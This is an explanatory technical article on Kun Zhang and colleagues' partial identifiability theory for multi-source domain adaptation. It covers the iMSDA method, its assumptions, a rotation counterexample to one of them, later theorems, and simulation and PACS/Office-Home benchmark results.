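# Kun Zhang's partial identifiability and invariance results for learning across domains

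## The problem of learning across domains

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with classifiers that learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another, such as photographs and sketches of the same animals. Each kind of data has its own distribution and is called a domain. In unsupervised domain adaptation, only the source domains have labeled data, and the classifier has to work on an unlabeled target domain.

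Kun Zhang is a professor of philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University, with an affiliation in machine learning, and also holds posts at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. He works mainly on causal discovery, which means inferring causes from data. He treats domain adaptation as a causal problem of determining which parts of the process that generated the data changed between domains and which stayed the same.

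Two papers are central here, both with Zhang as last author. *Partial disentanglement for domain adaptation* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2022) deals with classification. It appeared at ICML, and its arXiv version is titled *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*. *Multi-Domain Image Generation and Translation with Identifiability Guarantees* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) applies much the same idea to generating images.

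### What unlabelled data leave open

A good classifier for the target domain requires that domain's joint distribution of the input x (a picture) and its label y, meaning how often each kind of picture occurs with each label. The unlabelled target data give only the distribution of x. As Kong and colleagues point out, infinitely many joint distributions are compatible with a given distribution of x.

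A made-up example shows how bad this can get. Suppose the source domain consists of photographs of cats and dogs, and the only feature is whether the ears are pointed or floppy. The target domain consists of sketches, 65% of which show pointed ears. The last column gives the accuracy of the rule "pointed ears means cat".

| Per 100 pictures | Pointed, cat | Pointed, dog | Floppy, cat | Floppy, dog | Accuracy |
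|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (labels known) | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| Sketches, under covariate shift | 52 | 13 | 7 | 28 | 80% |
| Sketches, under label shift | 60 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 80% |
| Sketches, under mild conditional shift | 45 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 75% |
| Sketches, under severe conditional shift | 20 | 45 | 30 | 5 | 25% |

Every row has 65 pointed-eared sketches and 35 floppy-eared ones, so collecting more unlabelled sketches will never tell the rows apart. Other combinations besides these four are also possible, since the pointed-eared sketches could include any number of cats from 0 to 65 and the floppy-eared ones any number from 0 to 35. The rule's accuracy could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%.

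Solving this problem requires an assumption about how the domains differ. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Under label shift, which Zhang calls target shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Under conditional shift, the class proportions stay the same but the distribution of inputs within each class changes.

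Either of the first two assumptions determines how many of the 65 pointed-eared sketches are cats. If 80% of pointed-eared animals are cats in both domains, then 52 of the 65 must be cats. If 80% of cats and 20% of dogs have pointed ears in both domains, only a mix of 75 cats and 25 dogs produces 65 pointed-eared sketches. Conditional shift alone does not determine the number. The mild and severe rows both have 50 cats and 50 dogs, like the photographs, but the classifier fails in the severe row. Kong and colleagues chose this setting, so they need a further restriction on how the look of a class may change.

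### Why matching features is not enough

The most popular approach in deep learning is to try to remove the difference between domains. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) trained a network with a feature extractor that feeds two classifiers. One predicts the label, using source data only, and the other predicts which domain the example came from. A "gradient reversal layer" between the feature extractor and the domain classifier does nothing on the forward pass and multiplies the training signal by a negative number on the backward pass. As a result, the domain classifier learns to separate the domains while the feature extractor learns features that make this harder. Ganin and Lempitsky noted the similarity to the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other, one producing artificial samples and the other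 learning to distinguish them from real data.

The method beat the previous best results on the Office image datasets, but the theoretical case for it is weaker. Ganin and Lempitsky argued that matched features would carry source accuracy over to the target under covariate shift, and their argument depends heavily on that condition.

In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), including Zhang, give a counterexample that can be checked by hand. The source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those above −1/2 have label 1. The target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those below 3/2 have label 1. A single rule, "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2", labels every input correctly in both domains.

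Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input matches the features exactly, since both domains then cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the interval in the source and to the lower half in the target. Any classifier that uses the matched features therefore has source and target errors that add up to 1, so one with perfect source accuracy misclassifies every target example.

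This is consistent with the standard theory. The usual bound on target error has three main terms: the source error, the distance between the feature distributions, and the error of the best single classifier for both domains together. Feature matching shrinks the first two. In the counterexample it also raises the third from 0 to 1, and this increase can't be detected without target labels. Zhao and colleagues also proved that when the class shares differ between domains, any method that forces the features to match must incur some combined error across the two domains.

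Others found the same problem around that time. An appendix to *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives an example where feature matching yields at most 20% accuracy, worse than guessing, though plain training on the source would have transferred fine. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues more generally that, without overlap between the domains or some other assumption, it is impossible to tell a total failure from a success using the observed data.

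Kong and colleagues add the objection that a method that uses only invariant features discards those that differ between domains, even though these can still help predict the label. They prefer to keep the changing features and undo the change, which requires finding the hidden variables behind the data.

### When hidden variables can be recovered

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that is assumed to have helped generate the data, such as the lighting in a photograph. It is identifiable if, under the model's assumptions, the distribution of the observed data determines it up to some stated ambiguity. Many reasonable models have latent variables that are not identifiable. For example, rotating two independent standard normal variables, s₁ and s₂, by 45 degrees gives (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, which are also independent and standard normal. A linear mixture of the new pair can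 therefore explain any data that a linear mixture of the original pair can explain, and equally well.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the classical solution, which is to assume that the hidden variables are not Gaussian. Rotating them then generally changes their joint distribution. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this to recover independent hidden variables from observed mixtures of them, for example to separate several speakers recorded by several microphones.

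That works when the mixing is linear, but pictures are not linear mixtures of lighting and shape. The model has to be x = f(s), where f is smooth and invertible but otherwise arbitrary, and the method fails for this model. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, recall a result from 1999: for any two observed variables x₁ and x₂, there is a function of both that is independent of x₁. One such function replaces x₂ by its rank among all cases that share the same x₁. The rank is uniformly distributed whatever the value of x₁, so it is independent of x₁. As a result, x₁ itself, which might be a single pixel, can be mistaken for an independent component. Non-Gaussianity doesn't help, because a nonlinear function can give any variable any distribution.

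What does help is an extra observed variable u that affects the hidden ones. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner assume that the hidden variables are independent once u is known, and that the distribution of each depends on u:

log p(s | u) = q₁(s₁, u) + … + qₙ(sₙ, u)

The auxiliary variable might be a time index or a class label. In Zhang's work it is the domain, which costs nothing to record.

The two normal variables show why this works. Suppose that in a second domain s₁ has variance 4 while s₂ still has variance 1. The rotated pair, which was independent in the first domain, now has a covariance of 1.5, so the second domain rules it out. A false set of hidden variables has to look independent in every domain, and each new domain makes that harder. Zhang's lecture slides, *Causal Representation Learning*, sum up the case without u as "Independence alone is too weak."

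That example was easy because the mixing was linear. For general nonlinear mixing, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner's theorem requires 2n + 1 values of u, where n is the number of hidden variables, and those values must change the distributions in sufficiently different ways. With infinite data, each hidden variable can then be recovered up to an invertible change of scale. Hyvärinen and his co-authors admit that this variability condition is the one assumption in the theorem that is neither weak nor natural. In 2020, Khemakhem and co-authors applied the approach to the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks in which an encoder turns each input into a distribution over hidden variables and a decoder rebuilds the input from them.

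The requirement of 2n + 1 domains is hard to meet in domain adaptation. A model with 64 hidden variables would need 129 domains, and the two image benchmarks that Kong and colleagues used have four each. These earlier results also assumed that *every* hidden variable changes across domains, which seems wrong for pictures of cats and dogs. If most of what makes up a picture stays the same between photographs and sketches, fewer domains should be needed.

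### Minimal change

Zhang had been working on versions of that idea for about a decade. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), which he co-wrote, covers label shift, conditional shift, and the two together. The method reweights or transforms the labelled training data until their input distribution matches that of the target domain. For conditional shift, the model assumes that the features of each class are only shifted and rescaled between domains. This restriction makes the solution unique, but it is a strong assumption to make about real data.

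Two years later Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf, in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, used several source domains to loosen it. They start from the idea that in many classification tasks the label causes the features, as when the digit a writer has in mind causes the pen strokes. The class proportions p(y) and the distribution of features within each class p(x | y) then come from separate mechanisms, so knowing how one changed doesn't help predict how the other changed.

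Describing the data in the opposite order, with p(x) and p(y | x), loses this separation, as Stojanov, Gong and colleagues explained in a later paper with Zhang. In the label-shift row of the table, only the share of cats changed, from 50% to 75%. But this changes both p(x) and p(y | x), which makes the shift look larger than it is. The share of pictures with pointed ears rose from 50% to 65%, and the chance that a pointed-eared animal is a cat rose from 80% to 92%.

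The 2015 paper assumes that each class's distribution in the target domain is a weighted mixture of that class's distributions in the source domains. The method adjusts the weights until the mixture reproduces the unlabelled target data, and under a linear independence condition only the correct solution does so. A few source domains are more likely to be enough to represent the target when each class's distribution can vary in fewer ways. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2020) removed the need to know beforehand what changes. They learn a graph from the source data that encodes which factors of the distribution vary, and treat prediction in the target domain as inference on that graph.

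Kong and colleagues applied the principle of minimal change to hidden variables. In their model, a picture comes from an invariant part z_c (content), whose distribution is the same in every domain, and a changing part z_s (style), whose distribution differs. Minimal change then means that the changing part should have as few dimensions as possible and that the domain should act on it simply. Each changing variable is a monotonic function of a domain-free version of itself, z̃_s. Their example is a generic background pattern that becomes sand in one domain and trees in another. They learn these functions with a normalizing flow, a neural network that is invertible by construction and allows exact computation of probability densities.

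They use handwritten digits to illustrate what goes wrong otherwise. Each domain contains the digits 0 to 9, all rotated by an angle specific to that domain. If the domain may influence every hidden variable freely, a model can produce flawless digits at every angle and still map 1 in one domain to 9 in another. The model matches the distribution of images in each domain perfectly, so the error can't be detected from the training data. A classifier that learned to associate a hidden code with 1 would then label the 9s in the target domain as 1s. If the domain can change only something like the angle, the model should be unable to swap digits.

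The thought experiment is persuasive partly because everyone already knows that the domains differ only by rotation. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how photographs and sketches differ. Minimal change is the assumption that the simplest account of the difference is also the true one. Unlabelled target data cannot show whether this assumption holds, for the same reason that they cannot distinguish between the rows of sketches in the table.

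The same gap takes another form in image generation. Given unpaired photographs of women and men, the task is to work out which picture of a woman corresponds to which picture of a man. Infinitely many pairings fit the same two sets of photographs, so *Multi-domain image generation and translation with identifiability guarantees* again uses minimal change to choose among them.

The method also needs more than changes that are few and simple. Li, Cai and colleagues, again with Zhang as a co-author, wrote in 2023 that methods of this type tend to require enough domains, monotonic transformations and constant class shares, and that these conditions are hard to meet in real applications.

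## What the theorems prove and assume

### The model

In symbols, the model of Kong and colleagues has two steps. The domain u turns the domain-free style z̃_s into the style z_s, and a mixing function g combines z_s with the content z_c to produce the picture:

z_s = f_u(z̃_s),  x = g(z_c, z_s)

All domains share g, which is smooth and invertible, so a picture determines its latent variables. Each domain has its own monotonic function f_u, which acts on each style variable separately. The label y depends only on z_c and z̃_s.

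Since z_c and z̃_s have the same distribution in every domain, the label frequencies can't change either. A classifier that is perfect on photographs, half of which show cats, will therefore call half of the sketches cats. If 75% of the sketches show cats, it will mislabel at least a quarter of them.

Training produces a second model of the same form, with its own mixing function ĝ and latent variables ẑ_c and ẑ_s. This model must reproduce the distribution of pictures in every domain, including the target. The theorems are about how the latent variables of any such model relate to the true ones.

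### Recovering the style

Two assumptions apply throughout. A1 requires the density p(z | u) to be smooth and positive everywhere. A2, familiar from nonlinear ICA, requires all latent variables to be independent within each domain, so log p(z | u) is a sum of terms qᵢ(zᵢ, u).

A2 is a stronger assumption than it looks, because under it correlated features can't be separate latent variables. For example, if cats tend to have both pointed ears and long whiskers, the two features are correlated in any mixed collection of cats and dogs.

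By Theorem 4.1, enough variation between domains (A3, below) makes the style component-wise identifiable, meaning that each learned style variable is an invertible function of exactly one true style variable.

The proof starts with the function h that turns the learned latent variables into the true ones. Because both models give the same distribution of pictures, the change-of-variables formula gives, in every domain,

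Σ qᵢ(zᵢ, u) + log |det J_h| = Σ q̂ᵢ(ẑᵢ, u)

where J_h is the matrix of first derivatives of h. Now differentiate with respect to two different learned variables, ẑ_k and ẑ_l. Each term on the right contains only one learned variable, so the right side becomes zero:

Σ [qᵢ″ · (∂zᵢ/∂ẑ_k)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑ_l) + qᵢ′ · ∂²zᵢ/∂ẑ_k∂ẑ_l] + ∂² log |det J_h| / ∂ẑ_k∂ẑ_l = 0

The next step is to subtract a reference domain's equation from those of the other domains. This cancels the determinant term, because h is the same in every domain, and the content terms, because the content's distribution is also the same. Each style variable leaves two unknowns, the product of first derivatives and the mixed second derivative. Solving for all 2n_s unknowns takes 2n_s equations, and therefore 2n_s domains plus the reference domain.

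If the equations are independent, every unknown is zero, so each true style variable depends on only one learned variable. That learned variable must belong to the learned style, because a function of a variable with a fixed distribution can't have a changing distribution.

The proof uses no labels, so the target domain counts towards the 2n_s + 1 domains. The benchmark models have four style variables and would therefore need nine domains, but only four are available.

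A3 states the independence requirement. For every value of z_s there must be domains u₀, …, u_{2n_s} for which the 2n_s vectors w(z_s, uⱼ) − w(z_s, u₀) are linearly independent, where w lists the derivatives q′ and q″ of every style variable. For one Gaussian style variable with mean μ and variance v, q′ = −(z − μ)/v and q″ = −1/v. Three domains are enough:

| Domain (mean, variance) | q′ | q″ | Difference from first domain |
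|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −z | −1 | |
| (1, 1) | 1 − z | −1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 2) | −z/2 | −1/2 | (z/2, 1/2) |

The determinant of the two differences is 1/2 for every z, so A3 holds. If the domains differed only in their means, the second entry of every difference would be 0, and A3 would fail for any number of domains. A3 would also fail if only the variance changed around a mean of 0, because every difference would then be a multiple of (z, 1).

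This failure can occur when there are two style variables. Suppose both have variance 1 in every domain and only their means change. The 45-degree rotation is then undetectable in every domain, so the data can't separate the two original variables. This doesn't harm transfer, because a shift in the means can be undone just as well after the rotation.

### Recovering the content

The content variables have the same distribution in every domain, so variation across domains can't be used to separate them from one another. Theorem 4.2 therefore establishes only block-wise identifiability, which means that ẑ_c is an invertible function of z_c, with no style mixed in. The theorem relies on A1, A2 and a further assumption, A4.

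A4 concerns sets A of latent values that have positive probability in every domain and cannot be written as B × Z_s, where B is a set of content values and Z_s contains all style values. In other words, whether a point belongs to A depends at least partly on its style. For every such set there must be two domains with

P(z ∈ A | u₁) ≠ P(z ∈ A | u₂)

The proof is by contradiction. The learned content has the same distribution in every domain by construction, so its probability of falling in a given ball is also the same. If the learned content depended on style, then for some ball this event would involve a set of the kind A4 describes, and the event's probability would have to differ between two domains.

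### From latent variables to the target's labels

Given both theorems, Kong and colleagues can identify the target's joint distribution. A picture gives z_c and z_s, and inverting f_u gives z̃_s. The relation between these variables and the label is the same in all domains, so a classifier can learn it from the source domains. For the target u_T,

p(x, y | u_T) = ∫∫ p(x, z_c, z̃_s | u_T) p(y | z_c, z̃_s) dz_c dz̃_s

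The step from z_s to z̃_s matches quantiles. Suppose z̃_s is standard normal, and the style follows N(2, 1) in photographs and N(−1, 0.25) in sketches. A photograph with style 3 is one standard deviation above its domain's mean, and so is a sketch with style −0.5. Both have z̃_s = 1, so the classifier treats them alike.

This works only if f_u is increasing in both domains or decreasing in both. If f_u(z̃_s) were −1 − 0.5z̃_s for sketches, their styles would still follow N(−1, 0.25), but the sketch with style −0.5 would have z̃_s = −1. If the label depended on whether z̃_s was positive, a classifier perfect on photographs would get every sketch wrong. Requiring f_u only to be monotonic allows this reversal. The flow networks in iMSDA, the domain adaptation method that Kong and colleagues built on this theory, represent only increasing functions, so in practice the method assumes a common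 direction.

### A rotation that breaks A4

Kong and colleagues defend A4 by arguing that when the domains are numerous and varied, the chance of a set having equal probability in all of them is "very slim". That is reasonable for a single set picked at random, but A4 covers *every* set, including those built so that their probability can't depend on the domain. The counterexample below is not from the literature, so each step is shown.

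Let the content be two independent standard normal variables, and let there be one style variable. Define the learned variables by rotating the content one full turn for each unit of style:

ẑ_c = R(2πz_s) z_c,  ẑ_s = z_s

where R(θ) is a rotation by the angle θ. For any fixed z_s, the rotated pair is again independent and standard normal. So ẑ_c has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of the style, as the model requires. The rotation is smooth and reversible, so the mixing function

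ĝ(ẑ_c, ẑ_s) = g(R(−2πẑ_s) ẑ_c, ẑ_s)

is also smooth and invertible, and produces exactly the same pictures. Minimal change doesn't help, because the false model has the same number of style variables and the same functions f_u as the true one. But style has leaked into the content. The content (2, 0) stays at (2, 0) when z_s = 0 and moves to (−2, 0) when z_s = 1/2.

Let A contain every z whose rotated content lies in the ball of radius 1 around (2, 0). The rotated content has the same probability of landing in the ball for every style, so A has the same positive probability in every domain. But membership in A depends on style, as the two points just mentioned show, so A4 fails for any number of domains. The ball has to be off-centre because a rotation moves no points into or out of a ball around the origin.

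A simpler set shows that the problem goes beyond Gaussian content. It contains the points where the first content variable is above its median and the first style variable is positive, and the points where neither is true. Because content and style are independent, this set has probability exactly 1/2 in every domain. (If the style variable is never negative, zero can be replaced by any threshold within its range.) So A4 always contradicts the rest of the model, and no case satisfies the assumptions of Theorem 4.2 as stated.

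Its conclusion still holds when there is only one content variable. For a fixed style, the only smooth invertible functions that turn one given distribution on the line into another are the quantile-matching function and its mirror image, and neither can vary with style. With two or more content variables, the conclusion fails too, because one can turn two of them into standard normals by matching quantiles, rotate them, and turn them back. The benchmark models have at least 60 content variables.

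The closest published result is in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (2017), which points out that a fixed rotation of Gaussian content can't be recovered from unpaired data. The rotation here instead depends on the content's companion variable.

The rotation can also make transfer fail, even when the false model fits all the unlabelled data and every source label. In the table's three domains, let (0, 1) and (1, 1) be the labelled sources and (0, 2) the target, so A3 holds. Let the label be 1 when the first content variable is positive. The style is z̃_s in the first source and z̃_s + 1 in the second. The extra 1 only adds a full turn, so a classifier that receives ẑ_c and z̃_s can undo the rotation in both sources by turning back 2πz̃_s, and it labels both perfectly. In the target the style is √2·z̃_s, so the same classifier turns the content back by the wrong angle,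 and its accuracy is about 51%.

If a source domain also had variance 2, its labels would reveal this particular rotation, but Theorem 4.2 does not use labels. The example also does not show that iMSDA learns such rotations. In their simulations, Kong and colleagues draw content from the same two-dimensional normal distribution and still recover much of it, presumably because training favours simpler functions. That preference may be why the method works, but the theorems do not assume it.

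### Later theorems

*Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduces SIG, a successor to iMSDA with weaker requirements. SIG recovers the style variables only as a block, so the proof needs only one differentiation. This leaves n_s unknowns and lowers the number of domains required to n_s + 1. The earlier pair of style variables with changing means now meets the requirements, for example with means (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

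SIG also drops the monotonic f_u and allows label frequencies to shift. It sorts the latent variables into four groups by whether the domain affects them and whether they are relevant to the label. For this full model, the variation has to come from n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + 1 combinations of domain and label, where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the sizes of the three groups that are affected by the domain, relevant to the label, or both.

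Dropping f_u also removes the quantile matching that connected target pictures to source labels. The argument of Li and colleagues instead requires the target distribution of the latent variables given the label. The target has no labels, so the method uses predicted labels and an estimate of the target's label frequencies.

SIG keeps an assumption of the same form as A4, but only to identify the variables that depend on neither domain nor label. The rotation applies to those variables too, but this should matter less for prediction than it does in iMSDA because SIG's classifier doesn't use them.

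Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, drop the assumption of component-wise independence. Content variables may depend on one another, and so may style variables, as long as the two blocks are independent of each other. Their method learns an encoding whose content part has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of its style part. They prove that both blocks are then identifiable from as few as two domains. A second theorem removes the need to know n_c and n_s. It is enough to choose sufficiently large values for both and make the learned style use as few dimensions as possible, which keeps content information out of the style part.

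Shrestha and Fu's theorems also rely on A4's condition, which conflicts with block independence for the same reason as before. The rotated content has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of the style, so it meets both of their criteria. They acknowledge that they studied sufficient conditions and did not fully understand the necessary ones.

*Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) still uses the condition, and Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call it "standard" in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*. They allow content and style to be dependent, since lighting, for example, depends on an object's shape. The condition still fails when the number of domains is finite, because a classical theorem of Lyapunov on continuous distributions implies that some style-dependent set has probability 1/2 in every domain.

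However, Timilsina and colleagues also require that small changes in content and small changes in style move the picture in perpendicular directions in pixel space, which does exclude the rotation. In the rotated model, changing the style while holding the learned content fixed also rotates the true content, so the picture moves partly in a content direction. Their theorem uses this requirement only to identify the style and attributes the content result to the variability condition, but at least for this rotation, the perpendicularity requirement is what excludes the wrong content.

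Other results exclude the rotation by restricting g. *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances* (Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang, 2023) assumes that g is a polynomial and fits a polynomial decoder. The learned variables can then differ from the true ones only by a linear map and a shift, which rules out a rotation whose angle depends on style. Under further conditions on how the domains differ, the method recovers the stable block. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that some observed variables don't depend on some latent ones, and looks for the model with the fewest connections. The rotation adds connections, because a pixel that depended on only one content variable then depends on two and on the style. Both restrictions are hard to check for photographs.

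In *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), with Zhang again as last author, drop the assumptions of independent latent variables and fixed label frequencies, which they criticise as restrictive. In place of A4, they require 2n + 1 sufficiently different domains, where n counts all latent variables, plus one more domain for each direct link between latent variables. As written, this requirement forces every latent variable to change across domains, so no invariant block is left to rotate. It also brings back the need for many domains, which the 2022 paper was meant to avoid.

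Ng and colleagues give a new argument for the target domain. They divide the latent variables into causes of the label, effects of the label, and other causes of those effects. They assume that the label's effects vary between domains in only a few ways, and that there are enough source domains to identify those ways. If a linear independence condition also holds, matching the unlabelled target data determines the target's labels.

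### Which domains are covered

All these results describe models that match the distributions exactly, as if there were unlimited data and perfect training. Kong and colleagues also limit their claim to the domains "participating in the estimator learning", which include the target because its unlabelled images are in the training data.

The guarantee doesn't cover a domain that appears only after training. Its f_u is unknown and can't be determined from a single picture. For example, a style value of 3 corresponds to z̃_s = 1 if the new domain's style follows N(2, 1), and to z̃_s = 3 if it follows N(0, 1). The classifier might need to label these two cases differently, and telling them apart requires a collection of unlabelled pictures from the new domain.

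## Simulations and classification benchmarks

### How iMSDA works

iMSDA doesn't take pictures as its direct input, because autoencoders can be hard to train on high-resolution images. Kong and colleagues first pass each picture through a ResNet, an image-recognition network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The x of the theory is then the list of features that come out of the ResNet's last pooling layer. Anything the ResNet discards is gone before iMSDA starts, so the theorems can only apply to the latent variables behind the features. The method then has five steps:

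1. An encoder turns the features into a mean and a variance for each latent variable, and the method draws ẑ from the corresponding normal distributions.
2. Four of the latent variables serve as the style ẑ_s and the rest as the content ẑ_c. There are 60 content variables for one benchmark and 124 for the other.
3. Each domain has its own flow f_u. Running it backwards turns ẑ_s into the domain-free style z̃_s.
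4. A classifier receives ẑ_c and z̃_s and gives each label a probability.
5. A decoder receives ẑ_c and ẑ_s and tries to reproduce the features.

At first nothing distinguishes the style variables from the content variables. They acquire their roles in training, because only the style passes through the flows. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_cls + α₁ L_ent + α₂ L_VAE

The classification loss L_cls uses only the source domains and penalises a low probability for the correct label.

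The autoencoder loss L_VAE is the one that applies the identifiability theory. It has two parts. The first is the error in reconstructing the features, and the second measures how far ẑ_c and z̃_s are from a standard normal distribution. Because the second part uses the same standard normal for every domain, it pushes the content towards one distribution across domains and leaves the flows to account for the differences in style.

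The entropy loss L_ent is computed on the unlabelled target pictures and is lower when predictions are confident, whether or not they are right. A prediction of 50% cat and 50% dog has an entropy of 0.69, while 99% cat and 1% dog has 0.06. Kong and colleagues describe minimising this loss as maximising the information that the latent variables carry about the predicted label. This is true only if the overall share of each predicted label stays fixed. A classifier that called every sketch a dog with complete confidence would have an entropy of zero, but its predictions would carry no information.

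### Recovering known latent variables

The true latent variables of real photographs are unknown, so testing the theorems requires artificial data. Kong and colleagues simulated two content variables and two style variables, which a small neural network mixes. The content variables are standard normal in every domain. The style variables are also normal, but their means and variances are drawn at random for each domain, with means between −4 and 4 and variances between 0.01 and 1. The data have no labels, so the simulation tests recovery of the latent variables but not transfer across domains.

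The score for style is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between learned and true style variables when they are paired one-to-one to make that average as high as possible. A perfect match scores 1, while rotating two independent variables of equal variance by 45 degrees gives about 0.71. The score for content is R², the share of the variation in the true content that the learned content can predict. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with their spread.

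| Domains | Style (MCC) | Content (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 ± 0.12 | 0.59 ± 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.80 ± 0.15 | 0.74 ± 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.90 ± 0.12 | 0.84 ± 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.91 ± 0.09 | 0.85 ± 0.06 |

The scores improve with more domains and level off only between seven and nine. They do not jump at five, the number of domains the theorem for style requires here.

Kong and colleagues overstate these results when they say that they verify both theorems. In the simulation as they describe it, both style variables have the same variance within a domain. The two second derivatives in A3 are then always equal, so A3 fails for any number of domains, and the 45-degree rotation fits the data perfectly. Either the actual simulation gave each variable its own variance, or training found roughly the right variables for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

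The MCC may also overstate how well the method recovers style, because style varies far more between domains than within them. If the score covers all nine domains together, a learned variable that gave only each domain's mean would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the true one, even though it contained no information about individual examples.

An R² of 0.85 can't confirm the theorem for content, because the content is two-dimensional and normal, as in the rotation example. The score does rule out the full-turn rotation, which would have brought R² close to 0. But a slower rotation, of about 10 degrees per unit of style, would fit the data just as well and give an R² of roughly 0.85. The score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether style has leaked into the learned content in this way or the error is ordinary training error.

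The good recovery is encouraging evidence that the training procedure works, but the simulation had four latent variables and a small mixing network. The result might not carry over to real images with 64 latent variables.

Li and colleagues added labels in their simulation of SIG, so it tests transfer. The simulation has two content variables, two style variables, two classes and up to eight domains. When they used fewer than eight domains, they kept the target domain fixed and averaged over every possible choice of source domains.

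| Domains | Target accuracy | Style (MCC) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.8% ± 30.4 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 86.8% ± 26.1 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 92.3% ± 20.4 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 99.8% ± 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 99.8% ± 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 99.8% ± 0.0 | 0.90 |

Li and colleagues take this as support for their theorem, which requires only three domains here. But accuracy becomes dependable only with five domains, the number the older theorem requires. With three or four, accuracy varies so much across runs that some must have scored below 50%, which is worse than guessing between two classes.

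In SIG's defence, its theorem also requires the domains to differ in sufficiently varied ways, and some sets of three probably didn't. But someone with three real domains has no way of checking whether theirs do.

### Results on PACS and Office-Home

PACS contains 9,991 pictures in seven categories, divided into photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home has around 15,500 pictures of everyday objects in 65 categories. Its domains are art, clipart, product pictures without a background, and ordinary photographs. Each domain in turn is the unlabelled target, and the other three are the labelled sources.

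The table shows the accuracy of iMSDA and of two reduced versions from Kong and colleagues' ablation study, in which they removed one or two of the losses. The "best earlier" column gives the earlier method with the highest average in their comparison, which was T-SVDNet for PACS and MIAN-γ for Office-Home.

| Target domain | Best earlier | Classification loss only | Plus entropy | Plus autoencoder (full iMSDA) |
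|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: photo | 98.50 | 97.2 | 98.4 | 98.48 |
| PACS: art | 90.43 | 81.1 | 93.44 | 93.75 |
| PACS: cartoon | 90.61 | 79.2 | 89.03 | 92.46 |
| PACS: sketch | 85.49 | 70.9 | 87.29 | 89.22 |
| **PACS average** | 91.25 | 82.11 | 92.01 | 93.48 |
| Office-Home: art | 69.88 | 64.57 | 74.23 | 75.4 |
| Office-Home: clipart | 64.20 | 47.17 | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Office-Home: product | 80.87 | 77.77 | 82.83 | 83.5 |
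| Office-Home: real world | 81.49 | 79.03 | 84.2 | 84.47 |
| **Office-Home average** | 74.11 | 67.2 | 75.77 | 76.19 |

iMSDA's results were strong for 2022, with the best average on both benchmarks by a little over two points. On PACS it gained most on sketches, the hardest target, and tied on photos, where there was hardly any room to improve. Its one clear loss was on clipart, where MIAN-γ was almost three points better.

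However, Kong and colleagues copied most of the competing figures from earlier papers, and small differences in setup can affect accuracy as much as the choice of method. Li and colleagues later ran WADN, a 2021 method for label shift, with the same kind of pretrained network as the other methods. It reached 76.1% on Office-Home, about 0.1 points below iMSDA.

Similar caution applies to the PACS figures. A plain ResNet trained on the source labels scores 76.6% in the copied results, while iMSDA with only its classification loss scores 82.11%. Neither loss uses the target images, so the 5.5-point difference comes from the architecture and the training setup.

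### Where the gains come from

Most of the improvement comes from the entropy loss, which adds 9.9 points on PACS and 8.6 on Office-Home. The autoencoder loss adds 1.5 and 0.4 points, respectively. Without the autoencoder loss, the method still has a higher average than the best earlier method on both benchmarks.

This matters because the identifiability theorems don't use the entropy loss. They apply to models that reproduce the distribution of x in every domain, and only the autoencoder loss trains the model to do that. So a method that wasn't trained to recover the true latent variables would still have beaten the competing published methods.

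Kong and colleagues credit the entropy loss to two earlier methods, including T-SVDNet, so it can't fully explain iMSDA's lead over T-SVDNet. The rest of the lead could come from the setup as well as from the theory.

The entropy loss probably works so well because the pictures in each class form a cluster. If the source classifier already gets most of a cluster right, the easiest way to make every prediction confident is to move the boundary out of the cluster, which corrects the remaining pictures. But if the classifier gets most of the cluster wrong, the same process makes its predictions for the whole cluster confident and wrong. Swapping all the cat and dog labels wouldn't change the entropy, so this loss can't detect the kind of failure that the theorems are supposed to prevent.

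The autoencoder loss slightly lowered accuracy on clipart, from 61.8% to 61.4%, although Kong and colleagues write that it helps consistently. More than half of its gain on PACS comes from cartoons, where accuracy without it varied by ±2.4 points. They never tested the autoencoder loss without the entropy loss. The autoencoder loss might achieve some of what the entropy loss does, so these figures don't show how useful it would be by itself.

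### Four domains instead of nine

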